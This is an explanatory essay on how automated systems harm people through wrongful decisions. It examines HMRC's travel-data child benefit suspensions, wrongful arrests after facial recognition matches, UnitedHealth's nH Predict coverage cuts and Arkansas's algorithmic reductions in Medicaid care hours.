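About 6.9 million British families receive child benefit, and parents who move abroad generally lose it. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, has to rely on parents to report the move. In a pilot that began in 2024, it asked the Home Office to compare its list of claimants with airlines' passenger records and identify those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) covers the exercise from the pilot to its relaunch.

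HMRC knew the records had gaps. They showed that someone intended to fly, but not whether they did. They covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry could seem never to have returned. The same happened to people in Northern Ireland who flew out from Belfast and came home through Dublin and across the land border. The Home Office advised that the data could be used to start an enquiry but not to settle where someone lived.

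In the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax records first. If a parent had kept working in the UK during or after the supposed absence, they did not pursue the case. HMRC had planned to use similarly experienced staff when it expanded the exercise in August 2025, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff instead. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. A workshop of operational staff, analysts and policy staff made this decision, and no senior official was responsible for approving it.

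Two other changes made matters worse. Parents who had travelled to the European Economic Area now got a 14-page letter with 73 questions, which HMRC had not tested on anyone. The travel data covered five years instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, some parents had to account for absences that ended before their child was born.

By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries, suspending the benefit as soon as it opened each one. It told the auditors that these decisions were not automated and that staff had suspended payments by hand. But without the payroll records, staff had little to check the travel data against. In an internal report obtained by The Detail (*HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*), HMRC defended suspending first partly on the grounds that it had the effect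 of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". HMRC had suspended payments to one mother who did not board her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and to another who missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

#### How many were wrong

HMRC, ministers, auditors and journalists have given several figures for this exercise, and they are easy to confuse.

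| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 61% | 2,245 ineligible claimants | 3,656 enquiries, opened after the payroll check |
| Pilot, 54% | The same 2,245 claimants | 4,183 matches, before the payroll check |
| First rollout, 38% | 9,010 ineligible claimants | 23,794 matches, all of which became enquiries |
| First rollout, 59% | 14,156 claimants confirmed eligible or cleared by a late payroll check | The same 23,794 |
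| First rollout, 71% | 17,048 claims that HMRC had recorded as reinstated | The same 23,794 |

The pilot's two figures, 61% and 54%, differ only because they use different denominators. The auditors used matches as the denominator because the payroll check came before the enquiry in the pilot but after it in the rollout. Comparing the pilot's 61% with the rollout's 38% would make the rollout look worse than it was, because the 61% leaves out the easiest mistakes, which the payroll check had already removed.

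The 71% has a different explanation. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, reported it in January 2026 from what HMRC had told MPs about the position at the end of December. It has the same denominator as the 59%, so the difference must come from the count. HMRC later found that it had included cases it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In a September 2026 letter, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), corrected the number of eligible claimants at the end of December to 12,800, about 4,200 fewer than first reported. The November count of 14,994, which the minister Tomlinson (2025) had given to Parliament in *Child Benefit*, was too high by almost the same amount, which suggests that the same batch of wrongly included cases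 inflated both counts.

HMRC has since closed nearly all the remaining cases. By late July 2026 it had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300, or 39%, as ineligible. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure for eligible claimants, "over 8000". It apparently leaves out the 5,327 people whom the late payroll check cleared, although they had also lost their payments.

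Early results also understated the share of flagged claimants who were ineligible. Eligible parents tend to respond, while people who have emigrated often don't, so HMRC closed the eligible cases first. At the end of December, only 8% of closed cases had ended in a finding of ineligibility, far below the final share. HMRC's own estimate was too high. In mid-November it still expected 64% of cases to turn out ineligible, although by the end of that month it had confirmed 10,800 claimants as eligible and only 1,000 as ineligible.

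Even the final figures are uncertain. HMRC ends the benefit of people who do not answer, so some of the 9,300 may be eligible parents who never saw the letter or gave up. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal. HMRC also began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of the 14,400 may be ineligible people who took advantage of that. HMRC thinks this explains why the rollout found a smaller share of claimants ineligible than the pilot did.

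The evidence is clearer for Northern Ireland, where HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants and 744 of them (90%) were eligible. An official told MPs that the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases there, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. But 140 cases would be enough to reveal an error rate near 90% if anyone had counted them separately, although the payroll check may have hidden that rate by removing many of the eligible claimants early.

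#### Which mistake mattered most

Most criticism has focused on HMRC's failure to check payroll records before suspending payments. An earlier check would have protected the 5,327 people it eventually cleared, who made up only 38% of the wrongly suspended claimants. It could not have helped self-employed parents or parents without jobs, who do not appear in payroll records. The remaining claimants lost their money because HMRC suspended payments first and asked questions afterwards. HMRC had done the same in the pilot, suspending payments to 1,411 eligible families, and had judged the pilot a success.

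The threshold rule helps show why this was hard to justify. At current rates, waiting four weeks before suspending would cost HMRC £108 for an ineligible claimant with one child. Suspending an eligible parent for four weeks withholds the same amount from her, and she also has to answer questions, provide bank statements and cope with the worry. The two harms are not identical, because she will get her money back, while HMRC may never recover its money from someone who has emigrated. But if they are roughly equal, more than half of the agency's flags need to be right. This was true in the pilot after the payroll check, but in the rollout only 38% of flags were right.

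After parents and MPs complained, HMRC apologised, stopped opening enquiries and gave people more time, all within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. It also trained the temporary staff to do a simplified payroll check, which suggests that a workable check had been available all along. By the end of December it had closed 93% of the cases in which claimants proved eligible. It could not tell the auditors how long families had typically waited for their money.

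As of April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, about £63 each. It cited this and a low number of complaints as a sign that the effect on claimants had been limited. But like a count of appeals, these figures leave out everyone who did not complain or ask for compensation, and HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress. HMRC handled more than 22,500 telephone calls during the same exercise.

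#### The second rollout

HMRC restarted its enquiries in March 2026, opening 50 a week. Parents now have a month to reply before they lose any money, and another month before HMRC makes a decision. HMRC again does the payroll check first. The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. The first letter asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. At the start, a separate team checked how staff had handled every case.

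By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claimants ineligible. The final share found ineligible may well be higher, since cases where the claimant doesn't reply take longest to process. Even when half of the flags are wrong, they do much less harm if the first thing a claimant gets is a letter.

The auditors thought the idea worth pursuing and said HMRC should not be deterred from trying new methods. The pilot found fraud or error at a higher rate than HMRC's other checks on child benefit, which found it in about 50% of enquiries. Without travel data, HMRC had no reliable way to find people who had left the country and not reported it. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. The £60 million works out at more than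 £6,000 per ineligible claimant, or several years of benefit for most families, so it presumably includes payments HMRC would otherwise have made in later years. HMRC has not yet worked out what the repairs cost, and it now expects the exercise to save less than the £350 million announced in 2024.

HMRC could have made most of those savings and still warned people before suspending their benefit. Sending an emigrant a letter and allowing a month for a reply costs the state one more month of benefit, after which HMRC can stop paying. Suspending 14,000 eligible families without warning in the first rollout therefore saved very little extra money.

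### Losing the money first

In all four countries, people could lose money before anyone had heard their side. A wrongful suspension may only irritate a family with savings. At 2026 rates, a British parent of two loses about £180 in four weeks, and without savings she must borrow it, fall behind on a bill or go without. If HMRC pays the arrears in December, she may still have a late-payment charge from October. Australian and Dutch families faced demands many times larger when they were already poor enough to need help.

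Shame can also make an accusation harder to fight. Some Australians did not want to ask former employers for old payslips because doing so would reveal that they had been on benefits. A man named Taylor, who was living on a student allowance in Canberra when the letters came, told The Canberra Times that he had spent hours on the phone and felt he would have to defend himself in court. He had thought he was doing the right thing. People who believe the system is competent may be the most likely to assume that they made the mistake.

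A wrong flag also affects the claimant's family. HMRC's long form included 27 questions about the claimant's partner. Parents had to get letters from the school and the doctor to prove that their children lived in Britain, which meant explaining to both why HMRC doubted them. Before the rollout, HMRC had said the effect on eligible claimants would be a small additional administrative burden.

The auditors found that the exercise had damaged public trust, which can also undermine an agency's own work. HMRC depends on parents to report changes in their lives because it requires yearly confirmation only for teenagers over 16 and may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. A mother who lost her benefit over a holiday she never took has less reason to expect that telling HMRC about her next long trip will go well.

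## How does a face match become an arrest?

A person whom police wrongly pick out of a face database can be jailed, and may have to prove from her cell that she was somewhere else when the crime took place. That is more serious than losing child benefit and receiving a letter, as happened to a British parent whom HMRC wrongly suspected of emigrating.

### From a camera still to a cell

The process usually begins with a picture of an unidentified person, such as a frame from a bank's security camera. An officer or analyst loads this probe image into search software, which converts the face into a numerical template and compares it with the template of every photograph in a gallery. Many Florida police forces search FACES, a gallery that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office maintains. By 2022 it contained more than 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driving licence photographs, and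 at least 196 agencies had access to it. These figures come from ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), in which the Florida branch of the American Civil Liberties Union sues on behalf of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman.

Most gallery photographs are sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, but a probe image often shows a blurred face in shadow, turned away from the camera. The software still returns a ranked list of similar faces, and somebody has to choose a name from it. In 2018 a thief took watches from a Detroit shop. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in Robert Williams's case, the probe image was grainy and badly lit, and the man in it was not looking at the camera. Eyal Press reported in *The New Yorker* in 2023 that the search returned 243 photographs, with an old driving licence picture of Williams ranked ninth. Detroit police arrested Williams in January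 2020 and held him for about thirty hours. The city's former police chief, James Craig, once estimated that the software, used alone, would misidentify people 96% of the time.

An investigator who gets a name from a face match often shows a witness a photo line-up. If the witness picks the candidate, the investigator describes the evidence in a sworn statement and asks a judge for an arrest warrant. The judge has to find *probable cause*, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime, but normally sees only what the investigator chose to write. *Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) found that judges in Utah approved about 98% of electronic warrant requests and typically spent about three minutes on each. The high approval rate could mean that police mostly submit good requests, but three minutes leaves little time to notice what a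 request omits. Once the judge signs, officers in another county or state can make the arrest without knowing anything about the evidence.

### Why a witness adds so little

The software picks a candidate because he looks like the culprit, so a witness may well make the same mistake. The usual way of building a line-up makes this more likely. Police put the candidate's photograph alongside those of five "fillers", innocent people chosen because they look like him. If the candidate is innocent, he probably looks more like the culprit than any of the fillers do, so a witness who remembers the culprit fairly well is likely to choose him.

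How much a witness's choice should count depends on how much more often witnesses pick guilty suspects than innocent ones:

new odds of guilt = old odds × P(picked | guilty) / P(picked | innocent)

Suppose witnesses pick the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If detectives suspected an innocent man for a reason unrelated to his looks, such as an anonymous tip, witnesses might pick him 10% of the time. Being picked would then multiply the odds of guilt by six. If a face search found the innocent man because he resembles the culprit, witnesses might pick him 50% of the time, and being picked would multiply the odds by only 1.2. In the earlier example of a search through ten million faces, each candidate had about a 5% chance of being the culprit. Being picked would raise that chance to 24% with the first multiplier, but to only 6% with the second.

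These witness rates are illustrative, and the true ones will vary with the witness and the line-up. But Argueta and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion, as larger galleries led witnesses to pick the wrong person more often. The ACLU (2024) has argued in court that an identification based solely on a face search is "inherently suggestive". Useful confirmation has to come from something other than the face, such as a phone's location, a payment record or stolen goods in the suspect's home.

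### A 93% match in Jacksonville Beach

According to Robert Dillon's complaint, police had several chances to find such evidence during their investigation. No court has ruled on whether the complaint's allegations are true.

Late on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. An officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen with his phone, which produced a low-resolution picture of a partly shadowed face. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, circulated images of the suspect to other agencies. Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a FACES search and reported that it had matched the suspect to Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. O'Connell described the result in his notes as "a 93% match on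 facial features." Walters apparently did not mention how many other candidates the search had returned or their scores.

O'Connell called Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell said he was convinced it was Dillon. Dillon then phoned his local police and O'Connell's own department about the call, and someone at each told him it sounded like a hoax.

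The restaurant's manager had told O'Connell that the suspect was a regular customer. In January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, and she chose Dillon's, writing that she was 100% sure. She had been too busy that night to hear everything the man said to the girl. But she had seen him several times before, which should have made her a better witness than most. The police never showed the photographs to the girl.

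O'Connell also requested number-plate records for Dillon's two vehicles. Cameras had not recorded either of them in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. That proves little by itself, since the cameras could have missed his car or he could have travelled another way. It is much harder to explain how someone who lived 300 miles away could be a regular at the restaurant. The suspect had not ordered at the counter, so he had probably used an app, which might have recorded his payment details, phone number or email address. Dillon's lawyers believe the police never asked McDonald's for those records.

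The complaint alleges that O'Connell's warrant request omitted the plate search, the manager's remark about a regular customer, the distance to Dillon's home and Dillon's denial. It did include the 93% match and the fact that the manager had picked the same man as the software. A judge signed the warrant on August 1, 2024. When a deputy came to arrest Dillon later that month, his wife said he had never been to the place. "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville," the deputy told them.

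Dillon spent a night in custody, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. He could not work for about a month during the crab season and fell behind on his rent. Prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24, 59 days after the arrest. His photographs are still in FACES, so any later search could return him as a match again.

Jacksonville Beach police responded that the decision to go ahead with a warrant was solely the State Attorney's Office's. T.K. Waters, the sheriff whose office had run the search, said that if an officer offered him a face match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". Dillon is suing the city and Waters. Dillon originally also sued the Pinellas sheriff, who runs the database, but the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) no longer names that sheriff as a defendant.

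### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

In Dillon's case, one agency ran the search and another acted on it. The same thing happened to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee. A woman had used a fake identity card to commit fraud at several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face search on the card, and the software suggested a photograph of Lipps from social media. Lucas Heck, a Fargo detective, then requested a warrant. This account of the investigation comes from Lipps's lawsuit, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

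The photograph on a fake card may not show the person carrying it. Even a correct match would have shown only that Lipps's face was on the card, and the banks had video of the woman who used it. In her lawsuit, Lipps cites differences between the two women in build, facial features and tattoos.

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting, according to WDEF's *East TN grandmother held at gunpoint*. She says she had never been to North Dakota or on an airplane. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that she spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail. During that time, Tennessee authorities dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter, so the face match may not account for all of the delay. North Dakota authorities have since said they did not know she was in custody.

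After she was transferred to North Dakota, a court set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay. She got out on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee when the crimes took place. According to A&E, she says a five-minute conversation with a detective was enough to free her. By then she had lost her home and car.

The Fargo police at first denied wrongdoing. In March 2026 the chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted "investigative errors" and said officers should not have used the face recognition tool (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026). He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still active (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026). His interim successor told A&E that the original investigation "could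 have been more complete" and that the department had since adopted a formal policy on face recognition.

Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September 2026. The city denies all of her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently. One of her lawyers told Ratanpal that they had asked the authorities to state that she had no part in the fraud, but that nobody had done so.

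Police can also receive a match from a private company. In December 2019 someone made fraudulent withdrawals from a customer's SunTrust bank account. A bank investigator learned from an alert on Crimedex, a network for sharing information about crimes, that face recognition software had suggested Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, as a match. He compared her old arrest photographs with stills from the bank's cameras and told a detective in Montgomery County, Maryland, that this had "resulted in the identification of Williams", according to his memo, quoted in a letter from the ACLU to the county (2026). Police arrested Williams in June 2021. The investigator's comparison had the same weakness as a line-up, because he was looking for a resemblance that the software had already found.

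### What judges have decided

Detective Ryan Kilmer of Florence, Kentucky, used face recognition to look for a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. The software matched Alain Vizcay Osorio, and police arrested him in 2024, allegedly on the match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued, and in November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith ruled in *Osorio v. Kilmer* that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

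Meredith also refused Kilmer *qualified immunity* at this stage, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Osorio still has to prove his case.

The word "uncorroborated" leaves open whether a line-up would have been enough. Porcha Woodruff's case suggests that it might. Detroit police arrested Woodruff in February 2023 after a false face match and after a witness chose her photograph from a line-up. The ACLU argued in her case that such a choice cannot properly support a match, but after an April 2025 hearing, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled for the detective. Her case had reached a later stage than Osorio's, when judges look at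 evidence rather than allegations, and neither court's ruling binds the other. But if courts generally accept line-ups as corroboration, police can satisfy the rule in *Osorio* without learning anything new about the suspect.

Judges also cannot assess a match they don't know about. Cleveland police investigating a murder applied for a warrant to search the home of a man named Tolbert without telling the judge that they had relied on face recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio. They found evidence there and charged him with the murder, so the match may well have been right. But the trial judge excluded the evidence because the warrant was invalid, and prosecutors appealed. Police who hide a match can therefore lose a case even when the suspect is guilty.

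### Fifteen known cases

By June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false face match, up from 14 in April. In more than half of these cases, a witness had picked the wrong person from a line-up.

The true number is almost certainly higher. A case usually becomes public only if the person learns that police used face recognition, clears their name and finds a lawyer or journalist. Many people never learn that it was used. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* explains that a police report may say only that officers identified a suspect after reviewing footage "and subsequent investigation". Even among the known cases, Kimberlee Williams's arrest became public almost five years after it happened, and Christopher Gatlin's August 2021 arrest by St. Louis police took more than three years to come out.

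Two more cases are not among those the ACLU has named, and may have come to light since June. One is Osorio's. The other involves a 38-year-old father whom Payne (2026) calls "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. Jacksonville sheriff's officers wrongly arrested him, a court temporarily separated him from his daughter, and the case cost him $45,000.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because no public record shows how many face searches lead to an arrest. Police run more than 8,000 searches a month on FACES alone, but most don't lead to an arrest, so comparing the 15 wrongful arrests with the number of searches would understate the rate. Researchers would need to know how many people police arrested after a face match and how many of those people were innocent. A guilty plea doesn't settle whether someone was innocent, since an innocent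 person may plead guilty to get out of jail.

### The case for the technology

Police use face recognition because it can give them a name when all they have is a photograph. New York's police department said that in 2019 it received 9,850 requests for face comparisons and found 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murders and 66 rapes. These matches were leads, and the figures do not show how many resulted in convictions. The department long said that it knew of no false arrest in the city from a face match, but the ACLU now lists one, the arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025.

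The technology can also help innocent people. In Florida, Andrew Conlyn was charged with vehicular homicide. His lawyer used Clearview AI, a face search service built on photographs from the internet, to find a passer-by who had pulled Conlyn from the wrecked car. The man confirmed that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charge. The match was useful because it led to a witness who could give his own evidence.

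In NIST's tests, the best face recognition algorithms failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches in 2014 and about 0.2% in 2018. Those tests mostly used good photographs of people who were in the gallery. When the image is poor or the culprit isn't in the gallery, better software may just find a more convincing lookalike.

Some police uses of face recognition produce very few errors. In London, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and flag matches above a set threshold. Officers stop the people flagged and can speak to them and check their identification on the spot, so a mistake usually delays someone by a few minutes. The Metropolitan Police reported more than three million scans, 962 arrests and ten false alerts in the year to September 2025. Even so, eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black.

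### "Only a lead"

Suppliers and police departments commonly say a match is just a lead. Clearview includes a disclaimer with its search results. A template police policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) says face recognition improves public safety but does not establish probable cause by itself. Osorio's complaint describes a similar rule at the Florence police department, where Kilmer works.

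Many departments have ignored such rules. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* examined 23 police departments that had detailed records of their face searches. It found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people based only on matches, without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. One officer's report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Not all of the people arrested were innocent. The newspaper could study only departments whose records it could obtain, so its findings do not show how common the practice is nationally.

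Other rules are so vague that police can follow them and still arrest the wrong person. Jacksonville Beach requires officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination and not solely" on a FACES result. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably think a line-up satisfied this, because the policy does not define independent evidence. Sheriff Waters has described the proper standard, but his own office has still made mistakes. Besides arresting "Nick", it had Jalil Richardson brought from North Carolina over a car theft. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

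Detroit has adopted a stricter rule. Its police made three of the 15 known wrongful arrests, including those of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff. The city settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to change its procedures. Officers may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face match, or on a match followed by a line-up. They may put the matched person in a line-up only if they have independent and reliable evidence connecting that person to the crime. The settlement also requires training on the technology's errors, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used a match to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

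This rule would have kept Dillon's photograph out of the line-up, because O'Connell had no evidence except the match. The rule would probably hinder police little when they have the right person, since they could look for a phone record or a payment before approaching a witness. It could hinder them more in a street robbery, where the victim's memory may be the only other evidence. None of the known cases involves an arrest by Detroit police since the settlement, but such cases take so long to emerge that two years is too short to credit the rule. Indiana has a similar ban on arrests based only on a match and a line-up, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of matches in warrants.

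### Immigration agents' phones

Immigration agents in the United States often make arrests without asking a judge first, so a face match can lead to detention in far fewer steps. Since 2025 they have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and search government records for their names and immigration status. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, Illinois said agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

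Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, told 404 Media that immigration officials regard an apparent match as "definitive". He said that an agent may disregard a birth certificate showing American citizenship if the app indicates that the person is a foreigner. Agents who did this would be disregarding evidence that could expose a mistaken match. The Department of Homeland Security says that the app is lawful and uses a deliberately high matching threshold. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that agents in Oregon had scanned a detained woman twice and that the app had given them two different names, both wrong.

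## What happens when a trusted output denies care or misses danger?

A patient may never find out that a hospital's software failed to flag her, because no one notifies her, whereas someone whom immigration agents detain over a wrong face match at least knows that something has happened. If the patient dies, her death certificate will name an infection. If police software underrates the danger from a violent husband and he kills his wife, newspapers will correctly report that he killed her. Because each death has an obvious cause other than the software, few people check whether the software contributed.

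Errors that cut care are almost as hard to notice. The patient gets a letter, but it says a service is no longer medically necessary, which sounds like a doctor's opinion. If her health then declines, it might have declined even with the service.

Even a full count of false negatives would not measure the harm, because a miss does harm only if a flag would have made a difference:

harm from misses = people missed × share whom a flag would have brought help × share of those whom the help would have saved

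Researchers can often measure how many people a system missed, but they seldom know whether flagging those people would have led to help, or whether the help would have worked.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

About half of the people eligible for Medicare, the US health programme mainly for those over 65, get their cover through private plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans pay for *post-acute care*, such as nursing and physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, manages much of this care through its subsidiary naviHealth, which uses a tool called nH Predict.

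The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of about six million earlier patients. It then estimates how long she will stay, how much therapy she will have, how much function she will regain and what help she will need at home. The estimates are based on what usually happens to similar patients, and her own recovery may be slower.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle at home in Wisconsin in May 2022. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), he spent a month barely moving while the bones healed, and began physiotherapy in July. UnitedHealth stopped paying after less than three weeks, saying more days in the facility were "not medically necessary", although his therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced movement. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until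 he died there a year later.

Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict replace doctors' judgement. They say managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who did not. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) traces the 1% target to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023. Such a target would matter more than the tool's accuracy, since it would penalise an employee for allowing a longer stay when a patient was recovering slowly.

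UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. It says they pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the tool. The company says the tool helps staff plan ahead, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment.

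Even on this account, the tool can affect when coverage ends. The company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to stay, though the coordinators make the final choice. A patient with a short predicted stay may therefore be reviewed earlier than someone who is just as ill but has a longer prediction. An early review does little harm if the reviewing doctors judge every case well, but it gives them more chances to refuse coverage if they tend to do so too readily.

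#### What the 90% measures

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", a figure that has spread widely online. It is their estimate of the share of denials reversed on appeal, and they plead it "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but have not yet proved it. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the 90% figure and suggests that it comes from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market.

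Potter reports that insurers in that market refused 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. That makes roughly 307,000 reversals, or just under 10% of all refusals. The share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to about 98%, if every one was incorrect. As with benefit suspensions, we cannot tell from the appeals where in that range the true share lies. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and a reviewer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has since sent better paperwork.

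To measure nH Predict's error rate, someone would have to compare the discharge dates it predicted with when patients could safely have gone home, including patients whose coverage UnitedHealth never cut short. These numbers would not provide that comparison even if they came from UnitedHealth alone.

The plaintiffs' own cases also fit the 90% figure poorly. Carol Clemens and Frank Perry lost appeals to Livanta, an outside organisation that reviews such decisions for Medicare. Glennette Kell, whose leg was fixed in a frame with pins, won an appeal in September 2023, but UnitedHealth had issued a new denial the day before. Within a few weeks of her win, the outside reviewer upheld a later denial, and she paid about $10,000 to stay.

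Clemens went home in January 2024, fell three days later and was soon back in hospital with bleeding in the brain. The plaintiffs blame her early discharge. They may be right, but she might also have fallen in the facility. To attribute her injury to nH Predict, they would also have to show that it influenced the decision to end her coverage.

#### Where the lawsuit stands

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs pursue two contract claims, which depend on UnitedHealth's written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make its decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without a court deciding whether Lokken needed more days of care, and they could lose even if the tool predicted poorly. One of their main measures of damages is how much members overpaid for insurance, rather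 than the care they missed (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors. The plaintiffs got at least part of what they had asked for in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The company may withhold the tool's data, rules and source code. The documents will contain an error rate only if somebody at the company measured one, so Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* overstates the order when it describes it as requiring the company to disclose the AI's error rates.

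The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought its own reviewers, training and procedures as well as its software, so the increase alone doesn't show how much of it, if any, was due to the software.

As of late 2026, no court has ruled on whether nH Predict decides coverage, and no judge has certified the case as a class action. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline at a September hearing and asked both sides to propose changes to the others. Humana, another insurer that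 used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

### Arkansas: from answers to hours

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, needed help to get out of bed, wash and eat. Arkansas's Medicaid programme, which covers people with low incomes, paid for 56 hours of that help a week. In 2016 a state assessor came to her home, entered Dobbs's answers into a computer and told her that she would now get 32 hours. Lecher told her story in The Verge's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018).

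Until then, a nurse had judged how many hours of help each person should have. Under the new system, the assessor still asked a long list of questions, but written rules used about 60 of the answers, on symptoms, illnesses and abilities, to sort people into categories. The system used no machine learning. Each category had a fixed number of hours, so different answers to a few questions could move someone into another category and remove several hours of help a day.

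The assessor's answers could be literally true and still mislead. Lecher reports that one assessor recorded no foot problems for a person who had no foot. The supplier also made mistakes when it turned the rules into software. It installed a version that didn't account for diabetes. It also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people wrong results, mostly reducing their hours. These mistakes came to light after disabled people sued with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas.

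Dobbs lost 24 hours of help a week, or 43% of the total. People who need a carer to use the toilet cannot do the work of the missing hours themselves. In the court cases, people described going without food, staying in soiled clothes, missing treatments and becoming more isolated. Some got sicker. Anyone who did not know about the cut would have thought a bedsore or a fall was part of the disability.

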